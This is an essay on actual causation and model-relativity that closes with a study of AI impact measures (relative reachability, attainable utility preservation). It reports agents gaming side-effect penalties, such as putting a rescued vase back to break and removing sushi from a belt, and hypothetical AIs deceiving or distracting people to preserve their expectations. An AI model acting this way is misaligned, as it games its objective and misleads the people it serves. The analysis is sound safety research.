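Fischer accepts much of the criticism of defaults but finds a tension in it. If people should model only the possibilities they take seriously, someone who believes that the Queen is responsible for the flowers and the gardener is not will include the Queen in their model and leave out the gardener. The norm still has an effect, but it now affects the model itself, where it is harder to notice than in a separate list of defaults.

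Fischer's main example is a dispute about rescue ships in the Mediterranean. Frontex, the European Union's border agency, suggested that rescue missions near Libya had contributed to a rise in deaths at sea by encouraging smugglers and migrants to attempt more dangerous crossings. The research group Forensic Oceanography replied that the missions were only one factor in a complex causal structure. Fischer argues that models with defaults help resolve such disputes by separating disagreements about what happened from disagreements about norms. This is a good reason to represent norms explicitly in a model, but a realist can accept it, because one part of a model may record people's norms even if the causal facts depend only on the rest.

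### Whether the effects are too systematic to be a bias

Defenders of normality can reply that a wish to blame would not produce this pattern of effects. People rate a machine as more of a cause when it malfunctions, although few would hold a machine morally responsible. The direction of the effect also depends on the causal structure. People rate an abnormal event as more of a cause when the outcome needed two events, but as less of a cause when either event would have been enough. People who exaggerated the role of wrongdoers in order to blame them would be expected to do so in both cases.

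One model predicted this reversal by assuming that people judge normal events mainly by whether they were sufficient for the outcome, and abnormal events mainly by whether they were necessary. If either event would have been enough on its own, neither was necessary, so an abnormal event receives a lower rating. This is good evidence that norms do more than trigger blame. But it doesn't show that the judgments are correct, because mistakes can also be systematic, as visual illusions are.

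Further experiments would support Blanchard and Schaffer's view if the effect of relevant rules disappeared when people could compare cases and answer a separate question about who was responsible. If the effect persisted under those conditions, and for machines and good outcomes as well as for harmful acts, it would be hard to deny that normality is part of the ordinary concept of a cause.

Even then, a realist could retreat to Hitchcock's position and be a realist only about the underlying causal structure. "Cause" would then be like "weed". Whether a plant is a weed depends on what gardeners want, but whether it has roots does not.

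No survey can settle whether the boulder's fall caused the hiker to survive. A rule for identifying defaults would help the realist if it mentioned no human norms, could be applied before knowing the verdict, and distinguished the boulder's fall from Suzy's throw. If only moral or social norms could distinguish such pairs, the realist would have to reject the models, accept that the boulder saved the hiker, or concede that actual causation is not mind-independent.

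## Whether a more complete model would settle the verdicts

Many of the conflicting verdicts so far come from a model that leaves something out. The three-variable model of Suzy and Billy omits whose rock hit the bottle, and the smallest model of the king's coffee omits whether the antidote neutralised anything. A realist might hope that verdicts conflict only because the models are incomplete, and that a full description would give the true ones. Either the verdicts must eventually stop changing as modellers add variables, or there must be a complete model that gives them all at once.

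### Adding variables one at a time

Halpern and Hitchcock would let a lawyer object to a model if adding variables kept reversing its verdict. They also imagine an endless series of models, each adding a variable to the one before. If every model from some point on gave the same verdict, that would be a strong reason to accept the first of them as detailed enough. A realist could add that the settled verdict is the true one, in which case nobody needs a complete model.

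Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that new variables change the verdict about what caused what only when they create new paths. If either lightning or a match can start a forest fire, the model has one path from the lightning to the fire and another from the match to the fire. Adding a small brush fire along one of these paths leaves two paths and the same causes. But adding the two hits to the model of Suzy and Billy creates a third path, from Suzy's throw through her hit to Billy's miss, and the verdict on Billy changes. Halpern and Hitchcock offer this as an intuition and leave the mathematics for later.

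In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, Halpern (2014) first rules out extensions that change what the old model says about interventions. Otherwise, anyone could make Billy's throw a cause by inventing a second route from it to the shattering, which would give the throw an effect it lacked in the old model. A larger model is a conservative extension of a smaller one if every intervention on the old variables has the same results in both. Halpern compares this to looking at the same thing through a better magnifying glass.

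Halpern proves that under the 2005 version of the definition, even conservative extensions can reverse a verdict endlessly. For example, if a bodyguard puts an antidote in the king's coffee but the king would have survived anyway, the antidote is not a cause of his survival. If we add a variable for an assassin who could have poisoned the coffee but didn't, the antidote becomes a cause, because the 2005 version lets us suppose that he did poison it, and the king then lives only if he has the antidote. If we also add a variable for whether the antidote neutralises this poison, the antidote stops being a cause. Adding a second potential assassin makes it a cause again, and so on.

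Halpern finds the theorem disconcerting but doubts that it matters in practice, because we would probably have already noticed any variable that is relevant in ordinary circumstances. He then proves that taking normality into account can stop the reversals. Suppose that any situation in which a new variable departs from its equation is less normal than what actually happened. Then adding variables can't make a single event a cause if it wasn't one already. Two events together can still become a cause, but only once. In the story, normally no assassin turns up, so we may not suppose that one poisons the coffee.

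Halpern admits that this assumption is strong. It treats the new variables' actual values as normal, which he thinks is reasonable because people tend not to mention variables that take their expected values. A realist would need a reason that doesn't depend on what people expect. The assumption also fits badly with the modified definition. Under that definition, Suzy's throw counts as a cause because of what happens when we suppose that she doesn't throw and Billy's rock still doesn't hit. In that case Billy's hit, one of the added variables, departs from its equation, so the assumption would rule out the step that singles out Suzy's throw.

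The modified definition gives realists a different kind of stability. Halpern proves that a conservative extension preserves the truth value of every statement about interventions on the old variables. If an effect depends on an event while we hold certain facts fixed, we can hold the same facts fixed in the larger model and get the same result. An event that is a cause by itself therefore remains one however many variables we add in this way, so the verdict on a single event can change only once, from "not a cause" to "a cause".

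This rules out endless reversals without mentioning normality, but a verdict may still change to "a cause" too easily. For any two unrelated events that both happened, a modeller can add a backup that would have acted if the first had not happened, and make the second fail only if both the first event and the backup are missing. The extension is conservative, because without the first event the backup would have acted and the second would still have happened. But the backup did not act, and if we hold that fixed, the second event depends on the first.

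The realist replies that an extension counts against a verdict only if the backup it adds exists. A conservative extension is consistent with the old model but may still be false. Halpern's theorem shows that a small model's equations can't guarantee that its verdicts will survive extension. It doesn't show that the verdicts about any real episode would keep reversing forever as true models of it became more complete.

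### Two ways to add detail

We can also change a model's variables without adding or losing information. In an example that Halpern adapts from Ned Hall, Alice asks Betty how she will vote, and David asks Edward. Alice and David both report "Democrat", and a clerk records the two answers. David's report doesn't affect what the clerk records for Betty. If we replace the variable for Alice's report with one for whether the two reports agree, we lose no information, because David's report and the agreement variable together determine Alice's report. But if we then change David's report and hold the agreement fixed, the record for Betty changes, so in the new model, his report is a cause of it.

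Hall calls this result "plainly silly". Halpern replies that it would be reasonable in another story, in which the clerk learns only Edward's preference and whether Betty shares it. The realist can accept both judgments. In the first story, changing David's report would change whether the reports agree but would not change Alice's report, so the second model is wrong about the effect of that intervention. The facts of the story therefore settle which set of variables to use, although neither set is more complete.

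An example from Brad Weslake, discussed by Halpern, is harder for the realist. A lamp has three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1, and it is on whenever at least two switches share a position. Switch A is at 1, and B and C are both at −1. Most people would say that the positions of B and C caused the lamp to be on and that A's did not. But with three switches and three positions, at least two switches share a position exactly when some position is unused, so we can also say that the lamp is on whenever a position is unused. Position 0 is unused partly because A is not there, so on this description A's position seems to be a cause.

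Halpern gives each description its own larger model, with an added variable for each of the three positions. In the first model, the variable represents whether at least two switches are in that position, and in the second, whether the position is unused. Under both the 2005 version and the modified definition, A's position is a cause in the second model but not in the first. In the second model, we may hold fixed that position 1 is in use while moving A to 0. No position would then be unused, so the lamp would go off.

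Both models are conservative extensions of the same small model, and they have the same pattern of arrows, which run from every switch to every new variable and from every new variable to the lamp. Counting paths therefore can't show which verdict is right.

A realist can look inside the lamp. If it contains three detectors, each of which responds when two switches are in a particular position, the first model, not the second, describes the mechanism. But Halpern also allows what he calls structuring variables, which help a modeller organise a story even when nothing physical corresponds to them. A realist should be suspicious of these, because Halpern says that adding a variable commits the modeller to being able to intervene on it, and nobody can intervene on a detector that doesn't exist.

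If the lamp contains nothing that corresponds to either set of variables, the realist has only the small model left. In that model, A's position is a cause under the 2005 definition but not under the modified one. Further facts about the lamp would not remove this difference, because it comes from the definitions.

### The fish doorbell

Engineers use fault trees to show how failures of parts combine, through "and" and "or", into the failure of a whole system. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) applies all three versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition to such trees. Its main example is the fish doorbell in Utrecht, where an underwater camera shows fish waiting at a lock. Members of the public who see a fish online can ring a virtual doorbell, and the lock operator can also watch the camera. The lock stays closed if the electricity fails, or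 if neither the public nor the operator acts.

Suppose the electricity fails and the public doesn't ring, but the operator is watching. The lock stays shut. If EF, PF, OF and LF stand for the failures of the electricity, the public, the operator and the lock, the equation is LF = EF ∨ (PF ∧ OF). The original 2001 version of the definition lets us imagine instead that the electricity works and the operator isn't watching. The lock then fails exactly when the public does, so this version counts the public's failure as a cause.

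Now add a variable AF for the failure of the alert:

- AF = PF ∧ OF
- LF = EF ∨ AF

The operator was watching, so the alert did not fail and the actual value of AF is 0. For the public's failure to be a cause, the 2001 version requires the lock to fail when the electricity works and the operator isn't watching, even if AF is set back to 0. But the lock opens whenever the electricity works and AF is 0, so the public's failure is no longer a cause, even though we have only added a variable for an intermediate event.

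Adding AF creates no new path, since the public and the operator each still have one path to the lock. So the idea that only new paths matter is wrong, at least for the 2001 version (Halpern and Hitchcock were using the 2005 version). Gallow's principles also don't allow us to remove AF, because it has two parents.

The doorbell case has the same structure as the story of the prisoner and the loaded gun, which led Halpern and Pearl to revise their definition. Under the 2005 and modified versions, the public's failure is not a cause in either model. A realist can reasonably say that the 2001 version was wrong about the smaller model and that adding AF hid the mistake. Halpern shows that whenever the 2001 version counts an event as a cause and the 2005 version doesn't, someone can add variables until the 2001 version no longer counts it either. He warns that these variables may be unnatural.

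Caltais and colleagues also prove that, in a fault tree, the modified definition's verdicts on the basic failures depend only on which combinations of basic failures make the system fail, not on how the engineer arranges the events in between. This should encourage realists. Under the 2005 version, however, two trees that fail in the same circumstances can have different causes, and a part can count as a cause even if its failure never makes any difference to the system.

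However, the theorem applies only to systems in which an additional failure never repairs anything. A fault tree that uses only "and" and "or" can't represent how Suzy's hit stops Billy's rock from hitting an intact bottle, so the theorem doesn't apply to the cases of pre-emption that started the dispute.

Caltais and colleagues defend sensitivity to intermediate events. An alert might fail because the engineer overlooked some other fault, even though the public and the operator both do their part. On this view, AF is a separate event that someone could intervene on, and the larger model contains information that the smaller one lacks. This is a good reason to include the alert. It is less clear why the possibility of an overlooked fault that did not occur should affect whether the public's silence was a cause on a day when the operator was watching.

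### An empty clause

Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, describes a definition that is sensitive even to how the equations are written. It is the latest of seven that Andreas and Günther have proposed, and it requires that adding the cause to an incomplete description guarantee the effect. The description may leave out some equations, but not those of variables that descend from the cause. Andreas and Günther determine descent by which variables appear in the written equations. Adding the clause "C or not C" to every equation doesn't change the result of any intervention, because the clause is always true. But it makes every variable with an equation a descendant of C, so no equation may be left out when C is the candidate cause.

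Adding a tautology to an equation can change a verdict. Suppose that Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit the bottle at the same moment, and that Billy threw his because school had ended on time, as it normally does. To leave the shattering open, we set aside the fact that Billy threw and drop the equation that links his throw to the end of school. The definition allows us to set aside an unrelated fact only if it is deviant, and throwing a rock is. Adding Suzy's throw then guarantees the shattering, so her throw is a cause. If we now add "and Suzy throws or doesn't throw" to Billy's equation, his throw counts as a descendant of hers, so we must keep the equation. We can then leave his throw open only by setting aside the fact that school ended on time, which is not deviant, so her throw is no longer a cause.

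The fault lies in the definition, since nobody would conclude that causation depends on how people write equations. Beckers points out that the definition is easily fixed by using Halpern's test, on which one variable depends on another only if changing the second could make a difference to the first. A realist can treat both the empty clause and the 2001 verdict on the doorbell as defects in particular definitions. Unless better definitions are also model-relative, the model-relativity of one definition is not evidence that causation itself is relative.

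But this reply works only if we can recognise a better definition, and Beckers gives reason to doubt that we can do so from familiar examples. Andreas and Günther once held that structure alone distinguishes the railway lever from a case such as the trainee assassin with a supervisor standing by. One of their definitions gave the same verdict on three different models of the lever without mentioning deviancy, but their later definitions rely on deviancy to get that result.

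Beckers imagines that the victim survives the shooting and a trainee surgeon removes the bullet, while a supervisor stands ready to operate if she doesn't. This case has the same structure as the trainee assassin's, and the trainee surgeon seems to have caused the victim's survival just as the trainee assassin would have caused his death. But the supervisor should be ready to step in, so his readiness is not deviant, and the later definitions imply that the trainee's operation was not a cause. Beckers argues that if the experts change their minds about the standard examples, those examples are not fixed data against which to test definitions.

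### A gas cylinder without a single model

The realist's other option is to appeal to one complete model. Halpern and Hitchcock say that a modeller can always add more variables and that nature doesn't provide a uniquely correct set. That alone doesn't rule out a complete model, since it could have infinitely many variables. A more serious difficulty comes from a simple device that Hausman, Stern and Weinberger (2014) describe in *Systems without a graphical causal representation*.

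A water bath keeps a cylinder of gas at a constant temperature. A piston with a weight on it rests on the gas, and someone can either lock the piston at one of three heights or leave it free to move. Heating the gas raises its pressure if the piston is locked and its volume if the piston is free. McDonald gives the equations for both cases, which the table describes in words.

| Quantity | Piston locked | Piston free |
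|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Depends on the water bath | Depends on the water bath |
| Volume | Depends on the height of the piston | Depends on the pressure and temperature |
| Pressure | Depends on the temperature and volume | Depends on the weight |
| Height of the piston | Depends on where someone locks it | Depends on the volume |

When the piston is locked, the pressure depends on the volume and the weight makes no difference, but when the piston is free, the volume depends on the pressure. An ordinary intervention leaves the other equations unchanged, whereas unlocking the piston changes several of them and reverses the arrows between volume and pressure and between height and volume. Hausman and colleagues conclude that no single graph without loops can represent the device. McDonald infers that no universal model can exist, because a model that is accurate for the free piston can't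 also represent the possibility that it is locked.

A realist can resist this in several ways. One could drop the ban on loops and write equations with conditions, such as "if the piston is locked, the volume depends on the piston's height; otherwise, it depends on the pressure and temperature." The graph then contains one loop between pressure and volume and another between volume and height, although only one direction of each operates at any time. The realist could instead describe the device from moment to moment. The forces on the piston at one instant, including any force from the lock, determine how it moves, and its movement determines the volume an instant later. Such a model might need no loops, because pressure now would affect volume later and not the reverse. The realist could also accept a collection of models together with a rule for when each applies.

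These replies seem good but incomplete. They seem good because the realist is committed to facts about the cylinder, not to a particular notation. But the definitions in this debate apply only to models without loops, so a realist who allows loops needs a new definition. Describing the cylinder from moment to moment keeps the old definitions but adds many variables that we may hold fixed, and holding any of them fixed could make another event count as a cause.

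### A car in Seattle and a pandemic in Wuhan

McDonald grants, for the sake of argument, that there might be some other way to represent every possibility at once, but she argues that the resulting model would give absurd verdicts. In her example, a car is parked in the suburbs of Seattle on 21 May 1932, and the COVID-19 pandemic begins in Wuhan in December 2019. If the car had instead travelled through a wormhole to Wuhan and exploded, killing the first patient before the virus spread, there would have been no pandemic. This is wildly improbable, but McDonald takes it to be consistent with our best physical theories. In a model that includes every possibility, the pandemic therefore depends on the car's having been parked.

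The same argument works for almost any two events, as long as a signal travelling no faster than light could get from the first to the second. Nearly every event would then be a cause of nearly every later event it could reach. McDonald thinks a realist might come to accept this if the car were only an indirect cause, connected to the effect by a very long chain, but she finds it unacceptable that the car would be a direct cause.

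The realist can object to the word "direct". McDonald gets this result by combining the wormhole, the journey and the explosion into a single alternative to the car's being parked. But an explosion in Wuhan in 2019 is not a state the car could have been in on a street near Seattle in 1932. A complete model would surely have separate variables for the journey and the explosion, and the car's position in 1932 would affect the pandemic only through them.

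This makes the result less strange but leaves almost as many causes. A realist could accept them all, as Lewis accepted the Queen's failure to water the plant as a cause, and say that people mention only the few that interest them. That is much harder to accept here, because the Queen could have saved the plant by doing something simple, whereas the car could have prevented the pandemic only through an extraordinary series of events. If causation is this common, "the parked car caused the pandemic" is as true as "the virus caused the pandemic", and only people's interests distinguish the two claims.

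A better answer distinguishes completeness about what happened from completeness about what could have happened. The verdict on Suzy and Billy improves when the model includes whose rock actually hit the bottle, whereas the parked car becomes a cause only when the model includes a remote alternative. A realist can require every relevant actual fact and still limit the alternatives, for instance by asking what would have happened in the worlds most similar to ours. In those worlds the car is on another street, or its owner has driven it to work, and nothing goes through a wormhole.

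But the actual facts do not determine where to set the limit. Someone could know the position of every car in Seattle and every wire in the lamp and still have to decide which departures from those facts to consider. Lewis's ranking of worlds settles this in one way, and McDonald's modal profiles leave it open. A realist who wants a single verdict has to argue that one ranking is correct, and adding variables to the model does not provide that argument.

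## Whether an AI agent's impact can be defined without a representation

AI safety researchers faced a similar problem when they tried to measure how much an AI agent changes its environment. Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a room with a vase in its path. If its designers reward it only for delivering the box quickly, it has no reason to avoid the vase. They could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they would then need a penalty for everything else the robot might damage. An impact measure would replace these penalties with one formula that scores how much an action changes the environment, whatever the change is.

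### Why researchers wanted to avoid a list

*Low impact*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's page on the mathematics and AI safety website Arbital, explains why such a formula is appealing. People divide the world into variables and want an agent to leave the important ones alone. But their importance depends on complicated human values, so a list of them would be long and easy to get wrong. The list would also fail if the agent became able to affect something nobody had thought to include. Yudkowsky hoped that "change as little as possible" would be much simpler to define than "do nothing bad".

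Counting the variables that an action affects doesn't work as a measure of impact, because every event has some tiny effect on every later event it can reach. The twitch of a thumb very slightly moves atoms on the other side of the galaxy. This resembles McDonald's example of the parked car and the pandemic, where nearly everything is a cause of nearly everything later. Yudkowsky adds that the failure might not show up in testing. In an agent's rough model of the world, most of its actions would affect few things. If the agent later adopted a model in which every action affects every particle, all its actions would receive the same maximum penalty, so the penalty would no longer influence its choices.

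Yudkowsky therefore considers measuring the distance between what happens and what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Ideally, one general notion of distance would give sensible results whether the agent's model described atoms, quarks or chess moves. He presents this as a hope and doesn't supply a formula.

In 2018 the researcher Alexander Turner turned this hope into an explicit requirement that an impact measure be "representation-agnostic". If an agent did the same things with the same results but represented the world differently, it should calculate roughly the same impact. This is much like Gallow's Model Invariance, but requires only approximate agreement. Turner also wanted the measure to be independent of human values, and imagined a definition of impact that humans and aliens would agree on. He no longer endorses judging impact measures by his list of requirements,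 but this one is still a useful test of the three best-known proposals, which date from 2017 to 2019.

### Distance over many variables

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose that an AI should maximise

U = u − μR

where u is its success at the task, R is its impact and μ sets how much impact counts. Let X be the event that someone turns the AI on, and ¬X the event that the signal to turn it on fails. For each possible world w, let V<sub>w</sub> be the values that a long list of variables has in w. One of their definitions of impact is then

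R = max<sub>w</sub> |P(V<sub>w</sub> | X) − P(V<sub>w</sub> | ¬X)|

In words, R is the largest difference that turning on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values.

The representation is the list of variables. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using millions or even billions, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The list has to leave out anything too closely tied to the AI, such as its electricity consumption.

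Most of these variables need not matter to anyone. The hope is that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing at least some of them. This makes the measure less dependent on human values, but it still depends on how the variables divide up the possible worlds. Suppose there are 100 equally likely combinations of variable values without the AI, and 100 entirely different but equally likely combinations with it. No combination's probability changes by more than 1/100, so R is 0.01. If a coarser list of variables merges each hundred into a single combination, R is 1, although the AI has done the same thing.

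Using every detail of the world would not help, because a complete description includes whether the AI is on. The same completely described world therefore can't occur both with the AI on and with it off. Armstrong and Levinstein group worlds together so that they can compare the two cases.

They also consider comparing the general shape of the two probability distributions, for instance how widely each spreads over possible futures. This needs no list of variables, but it does need a way to measure how far apart two worlds are. Ideally, they say, the results would be very similar for many natural distance measures, so they are again hoping for agreement across representations.

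### States that the agent can no longer reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, look at what an agent can still bring about rather than how different the world is. In their models, a state is a full description of the environment at one moment. If s is the current state and s′ is the state in the baseline, the penalty is

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ<sub>x</sub> max(reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

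Here |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state x. In the undiscounted version, reach(s, x) is the highest probability with which the agent could ever get from s to x. The formula therefore gives the average loss of reachability. The agent gets no penalty for moving a chair if it can put it back, but it does get one for smashing the chair.

The representation is now the set of states. Suppose a robot can stand in either of two places and breaks a vase that would otherwise have stayed whole. The penalty depends on what the states record:

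| What a state records | Number of states | States the robot can no longer reach | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's position | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Its position and whether the vase is whole | 4 | 2 | 2/4 |
| The same, and which of three ways a whole vase faces | 8 | 6 | 6/8 |

In the last row, the robot could have turned the vase, so it could have reached all six states with a whole vase. The only other states are the two with a broken vase, one for each position. The room and the robot's action are the same in every row.

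Adding detail to the states can raise the penalty, lower it or leave it unchanged. If the states in the second row also recorded whether a lamp was on, and the robot could always switch it on and off, there would be twice as many states and the robot would lose twice as many, so the penalty would still be one half. Suppose instead that the states recorded k ways for the whole vase to face and m ways for the pieces to lie, and the robot could rearrange both. The penalty would then be k/(k + m), so a designer could bring it as close to 1 as they liked by adding detail about the vase, or as close to 0 as they liked by adding detail about the pieces.

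Multiplying every penalty by a constant, as Krakovna and colleagues do, can't correct for this when the robot compares two actions, because it doesn't change which penalty is larger. Suppose the robot can get past only by knocking over either the vase or a cup. If the states record three ways for the vase to face and only one for the cup, the penalty is 3/4 for breaking the vase and 1/2 for breaking the cup, so the robot breaks the cup. If those numbers of ways are swapped, it breaks the vase.

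Krakovna and colleagues observe that people value the reachability of some states much more than others, and suggest giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback. Suitable weights would stop the extra detail from affecting the measure, but the measure would then depend again on what people value.

### Auxiliary goals

A third proposal, attainable utility preservation, penalises changes in an agent's ability to pursue goals other than its own. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, assume that the designer supplies a set of these auxiliary goals, each of which assigns rewards. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

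Penalty(s, a) = Σ<sub>i</sub> |Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) − Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅)|

where ∅ is doing nothing, and Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) is how well the agent could do on goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The agent's reward falls by λ × Penalty(s, a)/Σ<sub>i</sub> Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅), where the designer chooses λ. Relative reachability is a special case, with one auxiliary goal for reaching each state and a penalty only for decreases.

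The auxiliary goals don't have to include what the designer wants. Turner and colleagues generated them at random and tested agents in small grid worlds, where an agent might push a crate into a corner and be unable to get it out again. Five random goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour. Their explanation is that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. Spilled paint, for example, interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor. If so, the exact choice of goals may matter little in practice.

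But each random goal assigned a random reward to every state, so no goal could depend on anything the states left out. If the states record only the robot's position, every goal depends only on where the robot stands. Breaking the vase then affects none of the goals, so the penalty is 0 however many goals there are.

Extra detail still affects the penalty. Suppose each goal gives every state a random score between 0 and 1, and its value is the best score that the robot can reach and keep. The best of n random scores is n/(n + 1) on average. With four states, breaking the vase lowers the average from 4/5 to 2/3, a loss of 1/6 of its original value. With eight states, it lowers the average from 8/9 to 2/3, a loss of 1/4. The penalty changes less than relative reachability does, but it still depends on whether the state description includes which way the vase faced.

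A designer can avoid this dependence on how a model distinguishes states by choosing the auxiliary goals first. Suppose the two goals are to keep the vase whole and to have the agent stand on the left. Breaking the vase makes only the first unattainable, so the average loss is 1/2 in every model that can express both goals, no matter how many directions the vase can face in that model. But if the designer adds two more goals, having the vase face the window and having it face the door, breaking it makes three of the four unattainable, and the average loss rises to 3/4. The measured impact then depends on which goals the designer chose instead of on how the model distinguishes states.

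In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used a larger environment, SafeLife, a set of games with billions of possible states. An agent there would need far too much experience to learn to pursue a random reward over everything it sees. So they trained an encoder, a neural network that compressed what the agent saw into one number, and used that number as the only auxiliary goal. For comparison, they also tried computing the number with a random formula instead of the encoder.

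They scored side effects by how much an agent disturbed the green cells in the game. The penalty did not refer to green cells, so the results are evidence that an agent can avoid damage its designers did not describe. A single number was often enough to reduce side effects, but it mattered how the agent obtained it. On one task, the encoder cut side effects by about a quarter compared with the same learning algorithm without a penalty, while the random formula made no difference. On a task where new cells kept appearing at random, the encoder cut them by 61% and the random formula by 48%.

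Turner's 2018 version had seemed to avoid states because its goals scored sequences of the agent's own actions and observations. The penalty was a weighted sum over all computable goals of this kind, so it depended on what the agent's sensors could detect. If the robot's camera could not see the vase, and none of the robot's possible later observations depended on the vase, breaking it would not affect the robot's ability to attain any goal. Dividing the same behaviour into smaller actions could also raise the penalty without limit, though Turner later tentatively thought he had solved this problem.

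### Impact on agents instead of on the world

Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2019), came to think that looking for the right description of the world was a mistake. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, he argues that an event has an impact on someone when it changes their ability to get what they want. He predicts that a $20,000 bonus would feel just as important to someone who had no idea what anything is made of as it does to someone who knows physics. If someone rearranged stars that nobody could ever reach, the state of the universe would change enormously, but it would not matter to us.

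These examples suggest that people do not have a fine physical description in mind when they judge impact. But TurnTrout excludes a "ridiculous" description that treats everything as a single state, and requires that a description let people represent what they care about. For anyone who cares about the vase, this requirement rules out the model that records only the robot's position. Whether a model is adequate therefore depends on what people care about.

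This is still less demanding than a list of what matters, because a designer could include the vase without knowing whether anyone valued it. But if the penalty averages over states, or over goals made from them, including everything is risky because irrelevant detail can change the result.

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, raised a further difficulty in a comment on TurnTrout's post. He pointed out that what people want depends on variables in their own models of the world, and those variables may not correspond to anything real. For example, some people believe in ghosts and want the ghosts to be happy. If an AI preserves people's ability to achieve what they expect to be good, it may have a reason to deceive them, because it would be enough for them to believe that the ghosts are happy. If it instead tries to preserve their ability to make ghosts really happy, it is unclear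 what it should preserve.

Turner agreed and gave the example of someone who is about to drive off a cliff and will soon realise it. Realising it would lower their estimate of what they can achieve, so an AI designed to keep that estimate high would distract them. He said the formal definitions were not good enough to be an AI's explicit objective. His practical method measures the AI's own abilities instead of people's, and is meant only to stop the AI from catastrophically disempowering people.

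In another comment, Turner said with low confidence that an impact measure might have to "choose two" of three properties: allowing large effects, needing no ontology (no prior account of what the world contains), and assuming little or nothing about human values. He thought attainable utility preservation could allow small good effects without an ontology or information about values. An agent that had large good effects while avoiding catastrophe might need an ontology, though not much information about human preferences.

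The claim about small effects is most plausible for a later form of his idea, which penalises an agent for becoming better able to achieve its own goal. The designers have already given the agent that goal, so they don't need to list states or choose auxiliary goals. The penalty is meant to stop an agent from seizing power, which would help it achieve almost any goal, but it does not cover ordinary side effects. For example, a robot that delivers boxes does not get better at delivering them by breaking a vase, so it would not be penalised for breaking one.

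### When a child would have broken the vase anyway

Even with an agreed representation, impact and actual causation can come apart. Suppose the robot breaks the vase a moment before a child would have knocked it over. The case is one of pre-emption, and the robot broke the vase just as Suzy's rock shattered the bottle. Now suppose instead that the child breaks the vase while the robot stands still. With states that record the robot's position and whether the vase is whole, relative reachability gives these penalties once the child's moment has passed:

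| Baseline | Robot breaks the vase before the child can | Child breaks the vase while the robot stands still |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| What would have happened if the robot had done nothing | 0 | 0 |

The robot caused the breakage in one case and not in the other, but neither baseline distinguishes them. The inaction baseline fails here for the same reason as the but-for test, although a measure that compares the two courses of events at every step may briefly register that the robot broke the vase slightly early.

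The starting-state baseline also has a practical drawback. In an experiment by Krakovna and colleagues, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person. Agents that used relative reachability or attainable utility with this baseline took the dish off the belt, because the person eating it would have been an irreversible change from the starting state.

The inaction baseline encourages a different kind of bad behavior. In another experiment, an agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt that would otherwise have carried it to destruction. Under some of the penalties, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back, so that it broke as it would have without the agent. To prevent this, Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that step. Once the vase is safely off the belt, doing nothing would leave it whole, so the agent is penalized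 for putting it back, provided that the measure covers enough future steps to include the breakage. But this doesn't help with the child, who would have broken the vase even if the robot had paused for just that step.

The Halpern–Pearl definition instead allows one to hold fixed that the child never touched the vase, in which case the vase would have survived without the robot. But this requires a variable for whether the child touches the vase, so one must again decide which variables to include. The definition also determines only whether something is a cause, which isn't enough to set the size of a penalty.

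Designers may not mind that the robot receives no penalty, because they want the penalty to guide its choices, and leaving the vase alone would not have saved it. Someone deciding who should pay for the vase, however, needs to know who broke it. The inaction baseline can also give bad guidance. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. Since a crash would spill the coffee in the car anyway, the agent receives no penalty for spilling it. Following the road would be a better baseline, but it is hard to define a comparable baseline for every task.

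Arbital gives a more serious example, credited to Stuart Armstrong. Two AIs share a task, and each would do all of it if the other stopped. Each calculates that its own inaction would change almost nothing, so each assigns itself almost no impact, even if their joint effect on the world is large.

Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that their measure differs from causation in another way. They compare probabilities given that the AI is on or off, but what the AI being on is evidence for may not be what it causes. They say counterfactuals might work better, but use ordinary conditional probability for simplicity.

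### Measures from 2025 and 2026

More recent work still depends on a representation, in some cases explicitly. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that existing impact measures are hard to apply to advanced agents because the measures require observable states, and these agents can work in open-ended environments that nobody can fully observe.

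Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adapts attainable utility preservation to an agent that can't observe the state directly. If b is the agent's probability distribution over states before it acts, b′ is the distribution it predicts afterwards, and u<sub>1</sub> to u<sub>k</sub> are auxiliary functions that score states, the penalty is

(1/k) Σ<sub>i</sub> |E<sub>b</sub>[u<sub>i</sub>] − E<sub>b′</sub>[u<sub>i</sub>]|

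where E<sub>b</sub> is the average under b. This allows for uncertainty about which state is actual, but not about which states there are. If none of them mentions the vase, breaking it can't change any of the averages. The formula also assumes that doing nothing would leave the world exactly as it is, so if the child broke the vase during the same step, the agent would pay for it.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure people's abilities instead of the AI's. A goal is a set of states that a person might want to bring about. If C<sub>g</sub> is the probability that the person attains goal g, reduced for delay, their power is

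I = log<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>g</sub> C<sub>g</sub><sup>ζ</sup>

where ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more. Someone who can attain any of k goals with certainty and without significant delay has log<sub>2</sub> k bits of power. Put a person in the robot's place in the vase example, with one goal for each state, and suppose that something else breaks the vase. They lose no power if the states record only position, one bit if the states also record whether the vase is whole, and two bits if the states also record which way it faces.

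Heitzig and Potham are aware of the danger. They considered axioms about how the measure should behave when someone refines the model, but left them out because they required complicated notation. They also warn that the level of detail in the world model and the choice of possible goals could lead to convenient but inaccurate models, and they call for independent attempts to find such faults.

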